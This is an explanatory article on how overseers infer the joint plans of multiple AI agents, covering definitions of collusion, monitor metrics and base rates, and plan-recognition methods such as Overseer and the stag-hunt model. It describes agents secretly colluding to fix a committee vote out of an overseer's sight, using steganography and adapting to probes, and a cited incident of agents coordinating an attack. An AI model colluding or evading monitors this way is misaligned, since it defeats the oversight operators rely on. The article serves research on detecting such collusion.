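# Inferring the joint plans of multiple AI agents from their messages and actions

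## What it means to infer a joint plan

AI agents are language models that send messages, use tools and make decisions on someone's behalf. They increasingly work in groups, and whoever runs a group may want to know its joint plan. A joint plan is a course of action that several agents pursue together, in which each agent's part makes sense only given the others'. An observer has to infer the plan from what the agents write and do, and the agents may have reasons to make this difficult.

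In a hypothetical example, four agents on a committee that awards research grants are considering two proposals, and the evidence favours the first. Before the meeting, two of them agree in private messages to get the second one funded without revealing their plan. All four then discuss the proposals in a shared channel, which an overseer reads, and vote at the end. During the discussion, one of the pair asks whether the first proposal's budget is realistic. A few turns later, the other replies that the budget is a worry and that the second team has a better record of finishing on time. Honest reviewers routinely make remarks like these. Here they are part of a plan only because of the private agreement, which the overseer has never seen.

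*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces fifty committee scenarios along these lines for testing monitors, in fields from medicine to cybersecurity. A monitor is a person or program that observes the agents and decides whether to raise an alarm.

### Reading one agent's goal

People routinely infer what one other person is planning. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, which means explaining and predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others. The review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* credits the term to Premack and Woodruff, and stresses that nobody has direct access to another mind, so its contents must always be inferred from observation. Applying the method to a program doesn't require deciding whether the program has a mind. Attributing a goal to an agent is useful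 if, for example, assuming that it wants the second proposal funded predicts its next message better than assuming that it is neutral.

The corresponding task in computer science is plan recognition, or working out which plan an agent is following from part of its behaviour. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys many methods that start from a plan library, a catalogue of goals with the steps that lead to each. The program searches the catalogue for plans that contain every action seen so far. Writing the catalogue is tedious, and an agent with a plan that nobody thought of will match no entry or the wrong one. Other methods replace the catalogue with a model of which actions are possible and how much time or other resources each one uses. They compute the best plan for reaching each candidate goal, and keep the goals whose best plans include the observed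 actions in the same order. Somebody still has to supply the list of candidate goals for these methods.

Bayes' rule turns the yes-or-no match into a matter of degree. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the rule for a single action, and it extends to a sequence:

P(goal given actions) ∝ P(actions given goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the goal was before the agent did anything. The middle term is the likelihood, which an observer estimates by imagining how the agent would plan. The better an action serves a goal, the more likely an agent with that goal is to take it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the product for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one. This calculation is called inverse planning because it works from actions back to a goal.

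Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of committee members secretly push the weaker proposal and the rest want the better one to win. A pusher raises doubts about the better proposal 60% of the time, and an honest member does so 30% of the time. After hearing such a doubt, the observer compares 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 with 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, which gives a 9.5% chance that the speaker is a pusher. The speaker then votes for the weaker proposal, as do 95% of pushers who raised the doubt and 10% of honest members who did. Multiplying by these rates gives 0.030 × 0.95 = 0.0285 for pushers and 0.285 × 0.10 = 0.0285 for honest members, so even after both the doubt and the vote, the speaker is as likely to be honest as not.

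All of this assumes that the agent follows what *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* calls the principle of rational action: people typically choose actions that are likely to achieve their goals, given what they value and believe. A language model that misreads the budget violates this principle, and an observer can mistake its error for strategy.

*The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (Huber, Durfee and Wellman, 1994) gives a worked example from an implemented system. Two military scouts advance by turns, one moving to the next stop while the other watches from cover. Scout A's program uses a probability network that links B's possible goals to the actions A might see. When B reaches the next stop, the network assigns a probability of 69% to B being in the middle of its move, 11% to B having finished it, and 49% to B dealing with an enemy,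 the last largely because that goal had a high prior. If B then goes into cover, the probability that it has finished its move rises to 83%. If B instead heads in another direction and enters foliage, the network assigns 97% to hiding being a goal that B is pursuing or has achieved, and 64% to B having detected an enemy. A has seen no enemy itself, but B's detour is evidence that B has, and the sensible response is to come to B's aid.

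Inferring a joint plan means considering far more hypotheses than inferring one agent's plan, because the observer usually knows neither the members nor the size of the coalition, the subset of agents that is colluding. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and twenty agents can form more than a million. Much of the evidence also lies in how the agents' actions fit together. Most of the plan-recognition methods that Albrecht and Stone tabulate assume that agents choose independently, meaning that, given everything seen so far, the probability of two agents' actions occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. This assumption is false for colluders, because each one's actions depend on a deal that the observer has not seen. But dependence alone is weak evidence of a joint plan, because agents that run on the same model will often make the same mistake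 without one. Distinguishing alliances from coincidence takes methods built for groups.

### What the observer has to go on

An overseer of AI agents may have up to four kinds of evidence: messages, actions, chains of thought and internal activations.

Messages are the easiest evidence to get. A transcript monitor, which reads only what the agents write, works even when the agents run on another company's models. But agents have more control over their messages than over anything else an observer sees. They can leave things out, lie, or use steganography (hiding a message inside one that looks ordinary).

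Actions, such as votes, trades, bets and code changes, are harder to fake than words, because a plan has no effect until someone acts on it. But actions come late (by the time agents vote, the harm may be done), and a single action usually fits several explanations. Actions also don't always match what agents say, which is why *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of agents, distinguishes direct, hidden and attempted collusion.

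A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. It can include an explicit plan or leave the plan out. Rose and colleagues cite research in which monitoring this reasoning proved fragile once training put pressure on it.

The remaining source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers inside it while it writes. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Rose and colleagues train theirs on agents whose roles they know, find a direction in the space of activations that separates colluding agents from honest ones, and score each new agent by its position along that direction. This requires access to the model's internals. The developer has that access, and anyone can get it for a model with downloadable weights, but most customers of a closed model don't have it. A probe also produces only a score, without describing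 what the agent is planning or why the score is high.

### When coordination counts as collusion

Even with a complete view of the agents, an overseer would still have to define which kinds of coordination are objectionable. For example, two committee members who privately agree to read the applications twice have coordinated, but no overseer would object.

Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, begin with the common notion of collusion, which has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. They keep the third part only. The harm is the same whether or not anybody kept a secret, they reason, and they prefer not to assume that software has intentions. Their formal definition compares two ways of playing a game in which every agent sees only part of the situation. Let π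 be a joint policy, a rule of behaviour for each agent, and let π′ be another. Pick at least two colluders and at least one victim from among the players. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim,

where U is the utility of the agent in question. The collusion is strong if both policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

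This definition includes two pricing programs that gradually reach high prices without communicating, provided the customers are players in the game. It also includes some accidents. For example, if two shops separately find a cheaper supplier and a third shop loses trade, the first two have gained at the third's expense relative to last month's policies. The strong version excludes this case because last month's policies were not an equilibrium, since either shop could have gained by switching suppliers on its own.

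It misses harm without a clear gain, and harm to outsiders. Rose and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. No agent ended up worse off, and none was obviously better off except by the goals OpenAI had set for the test. The damage fell on a third party. Rose and colleagues also doubt that language models have coherent utilities. That objection is stronger for a committee, where an agent gains nothing from either grant, than for a market, where an observer can see each seller's profit in the books.

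Their own definition does away with utility and lets an outside party, such as the operator of the system, decide which actions are harmful. A group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if

- all its members have communicated with one another by then, and
- all of them take the harmful action.

Communication here includes passing messages through a third agent and observing what another agent did earlier. The pricing programs therefore still qualify if each can see the other's past prices and the outside party regards the high price as harmful. This is tacit collusion, in which agents sustain a collusive outcome by reacting to each other's actions without exchanging messages. The definition excludes agents that each cause harm without any contact.

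The first form of the definition also requires causality, which means that for each colluder, there must be some communication whose removal would stop it from taking the harmful action. In the committee example, we can test this by deleting the private messages and running the meeting again. The condition is met if the pair then votes for the better proposal instead of the weaker one.

Rose and colleagues then drop the condition, because checking it takes counterfactual runs, which replay an episode with one thing changed. They could run such replays in their simulated committees, and plan to, but an observer cannot count on being able to. After a real incident, the websites, files and people that the agents dealt with will have changed. Even in a simulation, one replay would be weak evidence. Language models' output is usually partly random, so two runs can differ even when no message has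 been removed, and a colluder who heard the plan from two partners may still carry it out when one message is removed. As an easier substitute, they mention testing whether earlier messages help to predict later harmful actions, but they do not adopt it.

Without causality, the mathematical form of the definition requires only contact and harm. Two members meet it if they chat about the timetable beforehand and then both misjudge the proposals. A detector that is correct by this definition can therefore still be wrong about whether there was a plan.

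Coordination is the wider category. Rose and colleagues say that agents coordinate when they all make the same choice and each is no worse off when another makes it too. The agents don't have to communicate, and no one else has to be worse off. For example, drivers coordinate when they all keep to the right.

Some definitions of collusion require secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as secret coordination that departs from the designer's rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense, with or without direct messages. A reply to the LessWrong post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that only secrecy separates collusion from cooperation. In its example, agents on a big coding task are cooperating as long as they would happily tell an outsider what they are doing, and colluding once they want to keep their message board secret. This is close to ordinary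 usage, but the requirement is awkward for an overseer because two agents can fix a vote in an open channel that nobody happens to read. A definition that suits the overseer's purpose is coordination, secret or not, through direct or indirect communication, toward an outcome that harms others or that the operator did not approve.

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor typically scores each episode, such as one committee meeting, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of collusive episodes that it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent episodes that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to increase both. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this trade-off with a detector that identifies clowns by their large red noses, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph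 the reindeer.

Recall therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) set the threshold so that at most 1% of innocent episodes trigger the monitor, and then report recall. The result depends heavily on which innocent episodes are included. Theirs include groups that coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. The same monitor would probably look better if tested against ordinary meetings. The number of innocent episodes matters too, because with only 50, a single false alarm is a rate of 2%.

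Researchers often quote AUROC, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random collusive episode scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. (The name refers to the area under the "receiver operating characteristic", the curve of recall against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.) A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch little at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that 5% of innocent episodes score above every collusive one, and the other 95% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the monitor catches nothing, because the threshold has to be higher than every collusive episode's score. The two measures also diverged in an experiment that Mohsin and Rahman describe. When researchers warned colluding agents about a probe, its AUROC barely moved, but it caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold.

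Then there is the rarity of the thing itself. Take a monitor with 90% recall and 1% false alarms, and let collusion occur in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. In 100,000 episodes there are 100 collusive ones, of which the monitor catches 90. There are also 99,900 innocent ones, and 1% of those is 999 false alarms. Of 1,089 alarms, 90 are true, or about 8%. The same monitor looks very different where collusion is common:

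| Collusive episodes | True alarms per 100,000 episodes | False alarms per 100,000 episodes | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

Laboratory tests tend to fall near the top of this table. For example, Rose and colleagues run each committee scenario once with colluders and once without. Nobody knows which row applies to a system in actual use.

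Axelsson made the same calculation for break-ins at a small computer installation. He assumed that it produced a million log records a day and that about twenty of them were traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected the security officer to learn to ignore alarms from a detector that did much worse.

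An alarm that is correct 8% of the time still has some value, because it raises the probability of collusion about eighty-fold, which may justify a slower and more expensive check. If that second check were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, 89% of the episodes that both checks flagged would be collusive. Independence is hard to achieve, though, since an innocent meeting that triggers one monitor may well trigger the next.

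Frequent checking also raises the risk of false alarms. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per message, applied to 100 messages, would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of innocent meetings if its errors were independent. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy from sequential statistics. The monitor keeps a running ratio of the probability of the evidence so far under collusion to its probability under innocence, and raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 100. An innocent group then has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering an alarm, however often the monitor checks. This guarantee holds only if the monitor's probabilities for innocent behaviour are correct.

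### Three questions for every case

To evaluate any claim to have inferred a joint plan, a reader needs to know what the observer sees, whether the agents are trying to mislead the observer, and how anyone knows what the true plan was.

The observer's evidence can range from a few overheard messages to the activations of every agent. The observer may also know some things in advance, such as a library of the team's plans or the number of colluders. A method that works when given the number of colluders may not work without it.

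Albrecht and Stone report an old distinction between "keyhole" recognition, in which the observed agent is unaware of the observer, and "intended" recognition, in which it is aware. The vast majority of methods assume keyhole recognition. Colluders who expect an overseer are a harder case because they can shape the evidence. In the committee arithmetic above, a doubt about the better proposal counted against the speaker only because pushers raised such doubts twice as often as honest members. If both raised them equally often, the doubts would be worthless as evidence. Pushers would find it harder to disguise their votes, because the plan depends on them.

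The third question is easiest to answer in an experiment, where the researchers pick the colluders. But an agent may ignore its instructions or carry them out badly, so Rose and colleagues check what each committee did. A language model reads the public discussion and judges whether collusion took place, and a separate test checks whether all the colluders voted for the target. The model will miss a plot that left no trace in the discussion, and the voting test will miss an attempt that one colluder abandoned at the last moment. Outside experiments, nobody assigns the roles, so investigators have to reconstruct the true plan from the same kinds of messages and actions that a monitor would have used to infer it.

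## Following a helicopter team by overhearing its messages

Inferring a joint plan is easiest when the agents aren't trying to hide it. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Overseer, a program that follows a team of such agents by reading the messages they send each other. The team carries out a simulated evacuation of civilians from a threatened area. It has 11 to 20 software agents, including eight helicopter pilots, a route planner and an agent that looks up enemy threats. Four research groups built the agents separately, and the agents ran on computers across the United States. In trial runs, the human operators sometimes phoned each other frantically to find out whether the mission was on track.

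The operators could have made every agent report to a monitor, but this would have required modifying software in several laboratories and sending many more messages. For 11 agents in a 15-minute run, regular status reports would have taken about 50,000 messages, and reporting only the start and end of each plan would have taken about 2,000. In their ordinary work the agents exchanged only about 100 messages per run, or one for every 20 changes in an agent's activity, so Overseer had to infer the other changes.

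### What Overseer starts with

Overseer has access to the team's plan, which the operators had already written down because the agents needed it to work together. The plan consists of two hierarchies. The plan hierarchy breaks the mission, Evacuate, into about 40 team plans. The team first processes its orders, then flies its route (Fly-Flight-Plan), and then operates at the landing zone (Landing-Zone-Maneuvers), where some helicopters carry out Transport-Ops while others carry out Escort-Ops. The team hierarchy divides the task force into subteams, such as the transport helicopters and their escorts. Each plan has a team assigned to it, so the whole task force carries out Evacuate but only the transports carry out Transport-Ops.

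The messages are formulaic. In one, an agent tells the rest of the team to end the plan "determine-number-of-helos" because it now knows the number of helicopters. Kaminka and colleagues assume that the agents are truthful, so when an agent announces that a plan has ended, it has. But the plan "land-troops" occurs twice in the hierarchy, once for picking people up and once for dropping them off, and a message that starts it doesn't specify which. A message that ends a plan also doesn't always reveal what the agent will do next.

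### Updating on messages and on silence

The simplest version of Overseer tracks each agent separately. For every plan, it keeps one probability that the agent is carrying the plan out and another that the agent has finished but not yet begun the next one. When an agent announces that it has started plan X, the new probability is

P(agent is now doing X) ∝ Σ μ(W→X) × π(W→X) × P(agent has just finished W)

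The sum runs over every plan W that can come before X. Here π is the probability that an agent moves on to X after finishing W, and μ is the probability that it announces this move. Both can be estimated from counts in earlier runs. Suppose an agent announces "land-troops" when Overseer assigns a 20% probability that it has just reached the pick-up point and a 5% probability that it has just reached the drop-off point. If agents always land after arriving, and announce both landings equally often, the probabilities become 80% that it is landing at the pick-up point and 20% that it is landing at the drop-off point.

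When no message arrives, Overseer uses elapsed time to estimate whether a plan has ended. It gives each lowest-level plan a constant chance of ending at each time step, 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is one divided by the plan's average duration. A plan that lasts 60 seconds on average therefore has a 39% chance of having ended after 30 seconds. Overseer divides this probability among the possible next plans in proportion to (1 − μ) × π, the chance that the agent moves on to that plan without announcing it. If agents always announce a particular move, μ is 1 and the plan it leads to receives none of this probability. So if someone always reports that the team is starting work at the landing zone, silence is strong evidence that the team hasn't started.

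Assuming that a plan has a constant chance of ending keeps the calculation fast, because Overseer doesn't need to track how long the plan has been running. But the assumption is unrealistic. Flying a leg of the route took anywhere from 15 seconds to almost two minutes, and when the route planner crashed, the other agents waited a long time before giving up on it.

Tracking the agents separately gave an average accuracy below 4%. Kaminka and colleagues mainly blame the shortage of messages. Some agents hardly ever send one, so nothing corrects Overseer's errors about their timing. The number of agents probably lowered accuracy further, since the team's state is a combination of all their states. If Overseer were right about each of 11 agents 75% of the time, independently, it would be right about all of them only 4% of the time.

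### Treating the team as one

A message also affects the agents that receive it. When one transport pilot announces Transport-Ops, the other transport pilots normally start it too. Kaminka and colleagues therefore assume coherence, meaning that the members of a team agree on which joint plan they are carrying out. With 11 agents and 40 possible plans, requiring all the agents to be on the same plan reduces the number of hypotheses from 40^11, or about 4 × 10^17, to 40. Subteams can still do different things at once if the plan hierarchy allows it.

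An algorithm called YOYO\* applies this assumption by using a single copy of the plan hierarchy for the whole team. Take a message from the paper, in which one transport pilot announces that it is starting Transport-Ops, and suppose that Overseer has so far given a 70% probability to the team still flying its route and 30% to its being at the landing zone. The update then goes as follows:

1. YOYO\* looks up the sender, finds that it belongs to the transport subteam, and raises the probability that this whole subteam is doing Transport-Ops from 30% to 100%.
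2. It moves up to the parent plan, Landing-Zone-Maneuvers, and raises that to 100% as well. The probability of Fly-Flight-Plan falls to zero.
3. The escorts take part in Landing-Zone-Maneuvers too, so YOYO\* moves down the other branch and raises Escort-Ops from 30% to 100%.
4. It scales up the steps within Escort-Ops in proportion. If the escorts had a 20% chance of being on one step and a 10% chance of being on another, these become 67% and 33%.
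5. It moves up again to Evacuate, which was certain all along.

The algorithm is named after this up-and-down movement. One pilot's message has changed the probabilities for every helicopter, including escorts that sent no message.

Treating the team as a single unit also makes its messages easier to predict. Nobody can know which helicopter will reach the civilians first, but one of them will, and it will report their location. In YOYO\*, μ is therefore the probability that at least one member announces a move. Kaminka and colleagues estimated which moves the team announces by recording its announcements in earlier runs.

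This approach rules out some situations. For example, YOYO\* cannot represent the hypothesis that one transport pilot has gone off to do something else while the others carry on. Extra checks can detect many such disagreements, but the algorithm cannot track the two groups separately afterwards.

### Accuracy and cost

Kaminka and colleagues tested Overseer on complete runs of the evacuation, each lasting 10 to 20 minutes. At 22 to 45 points in each run, they compared Overseer's most likely hypothesis with what the team was doing.

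| Information that Overseer used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Timing, with each agent tracked separately | Below 4% on average |
| Coherence only, with ties broken at random | About 15–30 percentage points higher |
| Coherence and timing | Significantly higher again, but variable |
| Coherence and predicted messages | Better than coherence and timing in almost all runs |
| Coherence, timing and predicted messages | 72–97%, with an average of 84% |

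Predicted messages did worse than timing in two runs in which unusually many agents crashed or stopped responding. The predictions came from successful runs, and a team recovering from a failure sends different messages. The method was less sensitive to missing data than to these changes in behavior. When the researchers hid a random 10% of messages from Overseer in three of the runs, accuracy fell by less than 8% in two and by slightly more than 10% in the third.

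People found the task hard. Five novices who read the same messages, with copies of both hierarchies and the average durations, were right about 60% of the time. Overseer beat an expert, Kaminka, in two runs out of three and clearly lost the other. Kaminka already knew the test runs, so this comparison if anything favored the expert. The comparison with the novices was more favorable to Overseer, because their materials did not include the record of which moves the team usually announces.

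YOYO\* also reduced computing time. With M plans and N agents, a general-purpose probability network would take time exponential in M² for a single agent, which is infeasible for M = 40. Tracking agents separately takes time proportional to M × N, and linking every pair of agents to enforce coherence raises this to at least M × N². YOYO\* takes time proportional to M when nobody sends a message and to M + N when one agent does. In the worst case, when all the agents announce different plans at once, its time grows with M² + MN, but this never happened in the tests.

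### Why a sincere team sends informative messages

Overseer depends on agents announcing when the joint plan changes. A theory of teamwork explains why they would. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast drivers in a convoy, who are doing something together, with drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate just by following the rules of the road.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) examines what the convoy needs. Suppose driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home, and each intends to do this as long as the other does. If A realises it doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. Even if both drivers are considerate, B may pull over with engine trouble and A may drive on, thinking that B now knows the way.

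Their solution is a joint commitment to a goal. Both agents believe that they haven't reached the goal yet, both want to reach it, and each knows all this about the other. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, each of them must be in one of three states:

- it is still pursuing the goal;
- it has privately learned that the goal is achieved, and is trying to make this known to both; or
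- it has privately learned that the goal is impossible, and is trying to make this known to both.

An agent that learns the goal is achieved or impossible therefore replaces its commitment to the goal with a commitment to tell its partner. This is ideal for an eavesdropper, because the theory predicts a message whenever a joint plan ends.

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe (1997) turned the theory into software called STEAM, which later generated the evacuation team's messages. His earlier helicopter teams had relied on coordination rules written for each situation, and they failed in ways the theory would predict. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home without the others. STEAM agents reason about what their teammates need to know. They also weigh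 the drawbacks of sending a message against the risk of miscoordination, which is why the evacuation team sent 100 messages rather than 2,000.

The theory of collaboration in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) does not include the duty to tell, which Grosz and Kraus call "strong and rigid". In their theory, an agent that fails at its part will usually report this, because it still wants the group to succeed and reporting helps. But an agent that abandons the collaboration altogether will explain itself only if it has some other reason to, such as wanting to work with the same partners again. If agents can leave without a word, someone listening in can't conclude from silence that the team is still together.

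Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives no criteria for recognising true commitment or avoiding deception. It describes what a sincere team does, so an observer needs some other way to establish that a team is sincere.

### When the observer doesn't know the teams

Overseer did not have to infer who was on which team. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) studies the problem of an observer who does. It represents the observations as a table with a column for each agent and a row for each time step, where each cell contains an action. The observer has a library of plans, each a smaller table listing what each member of a team does at each step. The observer has to choose plans from the library and assign agents to them so that every observed action belongs to exactly one plan. Each plan has a score, and if several explanations work, the observer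 prefers the one with the highest total. Teams can change over time. In the paper's example, agents 1 and 2 work together for one step, and agent 4 then joins them for the remaining three, while agent 3 works alone throughout.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed explanation quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also quickly solve a large class of other problems that seem hard. The proof starts from a puzzle called exact cover, in which the solver is given a collection of overlapping groups and must choose some of them so that every item is in exactly one chosen group. Each item becomes an agent with its own distinctive sequence of actions, and each group becomes a team plan. What each agent did is then certain, and the only difficulty is working out which agents belong to the same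 team. The problem stays hard even if every team has exactly three members. With a single agent and a library in which every plan is written out in full, the time needed grows only polynomially.

This result is about the worst case, and an observer may well face easier ones. But Banerjee and colleagues already make the problem easier by assuming that the observer sees every action and has a library containing every plan. Their algorithm drops a partial explanation once no completion of it could beat the best explanation found so far. In 2,400 random problems with 20 agents, this saved more work when there were more solutions. When there are more solutions, though, the actions alone reveal less about what happened, and the choice among explanations depends on the scores that someone gave the plans.

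Later work uses general-purpose solvers. In *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Banerjee and Kraemer (2011) use a technique from operations research that generates possible matches between plans and agents as the search needs them, instead of listing them all first. Another approach turns the library and the observations into logical constraints. Missing observations may make it impossible to satisfy every constraint, so a solver looks for the explanation that satisfies them best. Rieffer-Champlin (2023) notes in the review *Team Plan Recognition* that this approach handles more situations than exact cover but can produce wrong answers.

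Other researchers use planning programs, an approach that *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) describes as planning in reverse. For teams, Argenta and Doyle's *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* considers different ways of assigning agents to goals. A planner works out how each proposed team could reach its goal given what its members have done so far. Rieffer-Champlin describes a later version that rates an assignment as more likely when its plans take less effort in total. As with a single agent, a list of possible goals and a model of the actions replace the plan library. But planning is slow, and two of the planning-based methods in the review ran out of time more often as the number of agents or actions grew. Six of the seven methods that Rieffer-Champlin tabulates need a complete record of what the team did, so their results come too late for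 an operator who wants to intervene.

### What changes with language-model agents

Kaminka and colleagues could rely on a known plan library, sincere messages and a known team because the people running Overseer also ran the agents. Someone who runs language-model agents is partly in the same position. If a company has its agents write, test and release software in a fixed order, it can list the steps and follow the agents' progress much as Overseer did. Messages in ordinary English are harder to match to steps than a message like "terminate determine-number-of-helos", but another language model can match them.

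The plan library doesn't help to recognize a plan that nobody assigned. For the grants committee, it would list the steps of reading the proposals, discussing them and voting. Two members who have fixed the vote go through the same steps, so a system like Overseer would correctly report that the committee had reached the discussion stage but miss the vote-fixing. Adding vote-fixing to the library would help the system detect only that kind of plot. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a method that needs no plan library, though it still needs a list of candidate goals.

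The assumption that messages are sincere fails only partly for colluding agents. Colluders need to keep each other informed for the same reason convoy drivers do. If one discovers that the second proposal is ineligible for funding, it has to tell the other, which would otherwise keep arguing for it. Their messages to each other should therefore be honest, and useful to an observer who can read and understand them. However, they can word their remarks in the shared channel to mislead or to carry a hidden meaning. Silence is also less informative, because colluders can settle everything in advance and then send nothing, and language models have no built-in rule like STEAM's that makes them announce when they drop a task.

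The assumption of a known team can be wrong, because an operator knows which agents it started but not which of them have formed a coalition. In that case, the coherence that greatly improved Overseer's accuracy would mislead it. An honest reviewer's message about assessing the budget would raise the probability that all four members were assessing it honestly, and YOYO\* could not represent two of them following a different plan. To consider that possibility, the observer has to treat the grouping of the agents as unknown, which is the part of the problem that Banerjee and colleagues proved hard.

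## Working out who is cooperating from actions alone

Overseer worked with known teams and could read their messages. An observer without either can still use the agents' actions. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that infers which hunters on a grid are working together just from how they move, without a library of team plans. For each possible team, it works out how the members would move if they were a team and compares this with how they did move. This extends inverse planning from one agent's goal to the relationships within a group.

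The hunters play a version of the stag hunt, a game that researchers use to study cooperation. Three hunters share the grid with two stags and two hares, and everyone moves at the same time. Hares don't move, and a hunter who reaches one earns 1 point. Stags move away from nearby hunters, so the hunters have to corner them. At least two hunters must step onto a stag's square at the same moment to catch it, and they split 20 points. The game ends as soon as anyone catches an animal.

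### How the program represents a team

Shum and colleagues build their hypotheses from three operations:

- Joint planning treats a team as a single agent that controls all its members. It finds the combination of moves that earns the team the most points in total, and each member makes its own part of that combination.
- Best response finds the moves that earn one agent the most, given how the others behave.
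- Replacement assumes a fixed rule of behaviour for some of the agents, which turns them into part of the scenery. The remaining agents can then plan around them.

The base level is a naive rule, such as moving at random. Suppose the hypothesis is that A and B are a team and C is on its own. To predict A and B, the program replaces C with a random mover and plans jointly for the pair. To predict C, it replaces A and B with random movers and finds C's best response. The program can also stack these operations. For example, it could find C's best response to a team of A and B that plans around a naive C.

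These hypotheses lead to different behaviour. A hunter who treats the others as random movers is unlikely to corner a stag, so will usually go for a hare, while two hunters who plan jointly will go for the stag.

Game theory's usual tool, the Nash equilibrium, would be less useful here. Shum and colleagues point out that it cannot explain why an agent would help a teammate when doing so leaves it worse off. Repeated games also tend to have many equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them.

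### From predictions back to teams

Real agents don't always make the best move, so the program converts the value of each move into a probability:

P(move given hypothesis) ∝ exp(β × value of the move)

A move's value is the number of points the planner expects to follow from it. The constant β describes how reliably agents pick the best move. At β = 0 they move at random. At β = 1, a move worth one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 5 it is 148 times as likely. Bayes' rule then works as it does for one agent, except that the hypotheses are about teams.

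Suppose, using invented numbers, that hunters A and B are near a stag that neither can catch alone, and each has a hare nearby. An observer initially believes there is a 10% chance that they are a team. Teammates step toward the stag 80% of the time. At first the hares lie in roughly the same direction as the stag, so a hunter acting alone would also step toward the stag 50% of the time. After that the hares are off to the side, so a lone hunter would step toward the stag only 20% of the time.

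| What the hunters do | Probability if a team | Probability if separate | Odds of team to separate | Chance of a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |
| Both step toward the stag | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |
| Both step toward it again | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |
| A continues, but B turns back for its hare | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.52 to 1 | 34% |

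The first two steps look the same, but the second is much stronger evidence of cooperation, because by then a lone hunter has no good reason to take it. The observer therefore needs a good model of how agents act when they aren't cooperating, as well as when they are. In the last row, one move by B cancels most of the earlier evidence for a team.

Within each hypothesis, the observer treats the two hunters' choices as independent and multiplies their probabilities. Their moves are still linked overall, because seeing A head for the stag raises the probability that the two are a team, and so the probability that B will head there too. Most of the methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey leave out this kind of dependence.

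### Agreement with human observers

Shum and colleagues showed 37 people in the United States nine stag-hunt scenes, a few moves at a time. At three points in each scene, the participants used a slider to rate how likely it was that each pair of hunters was cooperating. The program rated the same scenes, starting with equal probabilities for all its hypotheses.

In *Theory of Minds*, the program's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. When the program used only its most likely hypothesis instead of weighing them all, the correlation fell to 0.86 and the typical error rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants also predicted the hunters' next moves. The program's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a model in which hunters respond to each other but never plan jointly.

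A single move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, B and C seemed to be cornering a stag until C went for a hare at the last minute, and the program's estimate that they were a team quickly fell. The program's judgments were generally more confident than the participants'. But in one scene people recognised a team sooner, perhaps because they expect more cooperation than the program's equal starting probabilities imply.

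These figures measure agreement with people, who were also guessing, so they don't show how often the program would identify a real team. The scenes were also fairly easy in one respect, since hunters can only catch a stag by converging on it. A crude rule that treats hunters approaching the same stag as a team might have done well too. Shum and colleagues propose harder tests, with doors and hunters who can block each other, where such a rule would fail.

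A selfish hunter's moves could also look just like a teammate's. Such a hunter might go for the stag because it predicts that another hunter will, and half a stag is worth ten hares. It would have made no commitment to anyone. The program did not consider this possibility in the experiments, because it used only hypotheses one level deep.

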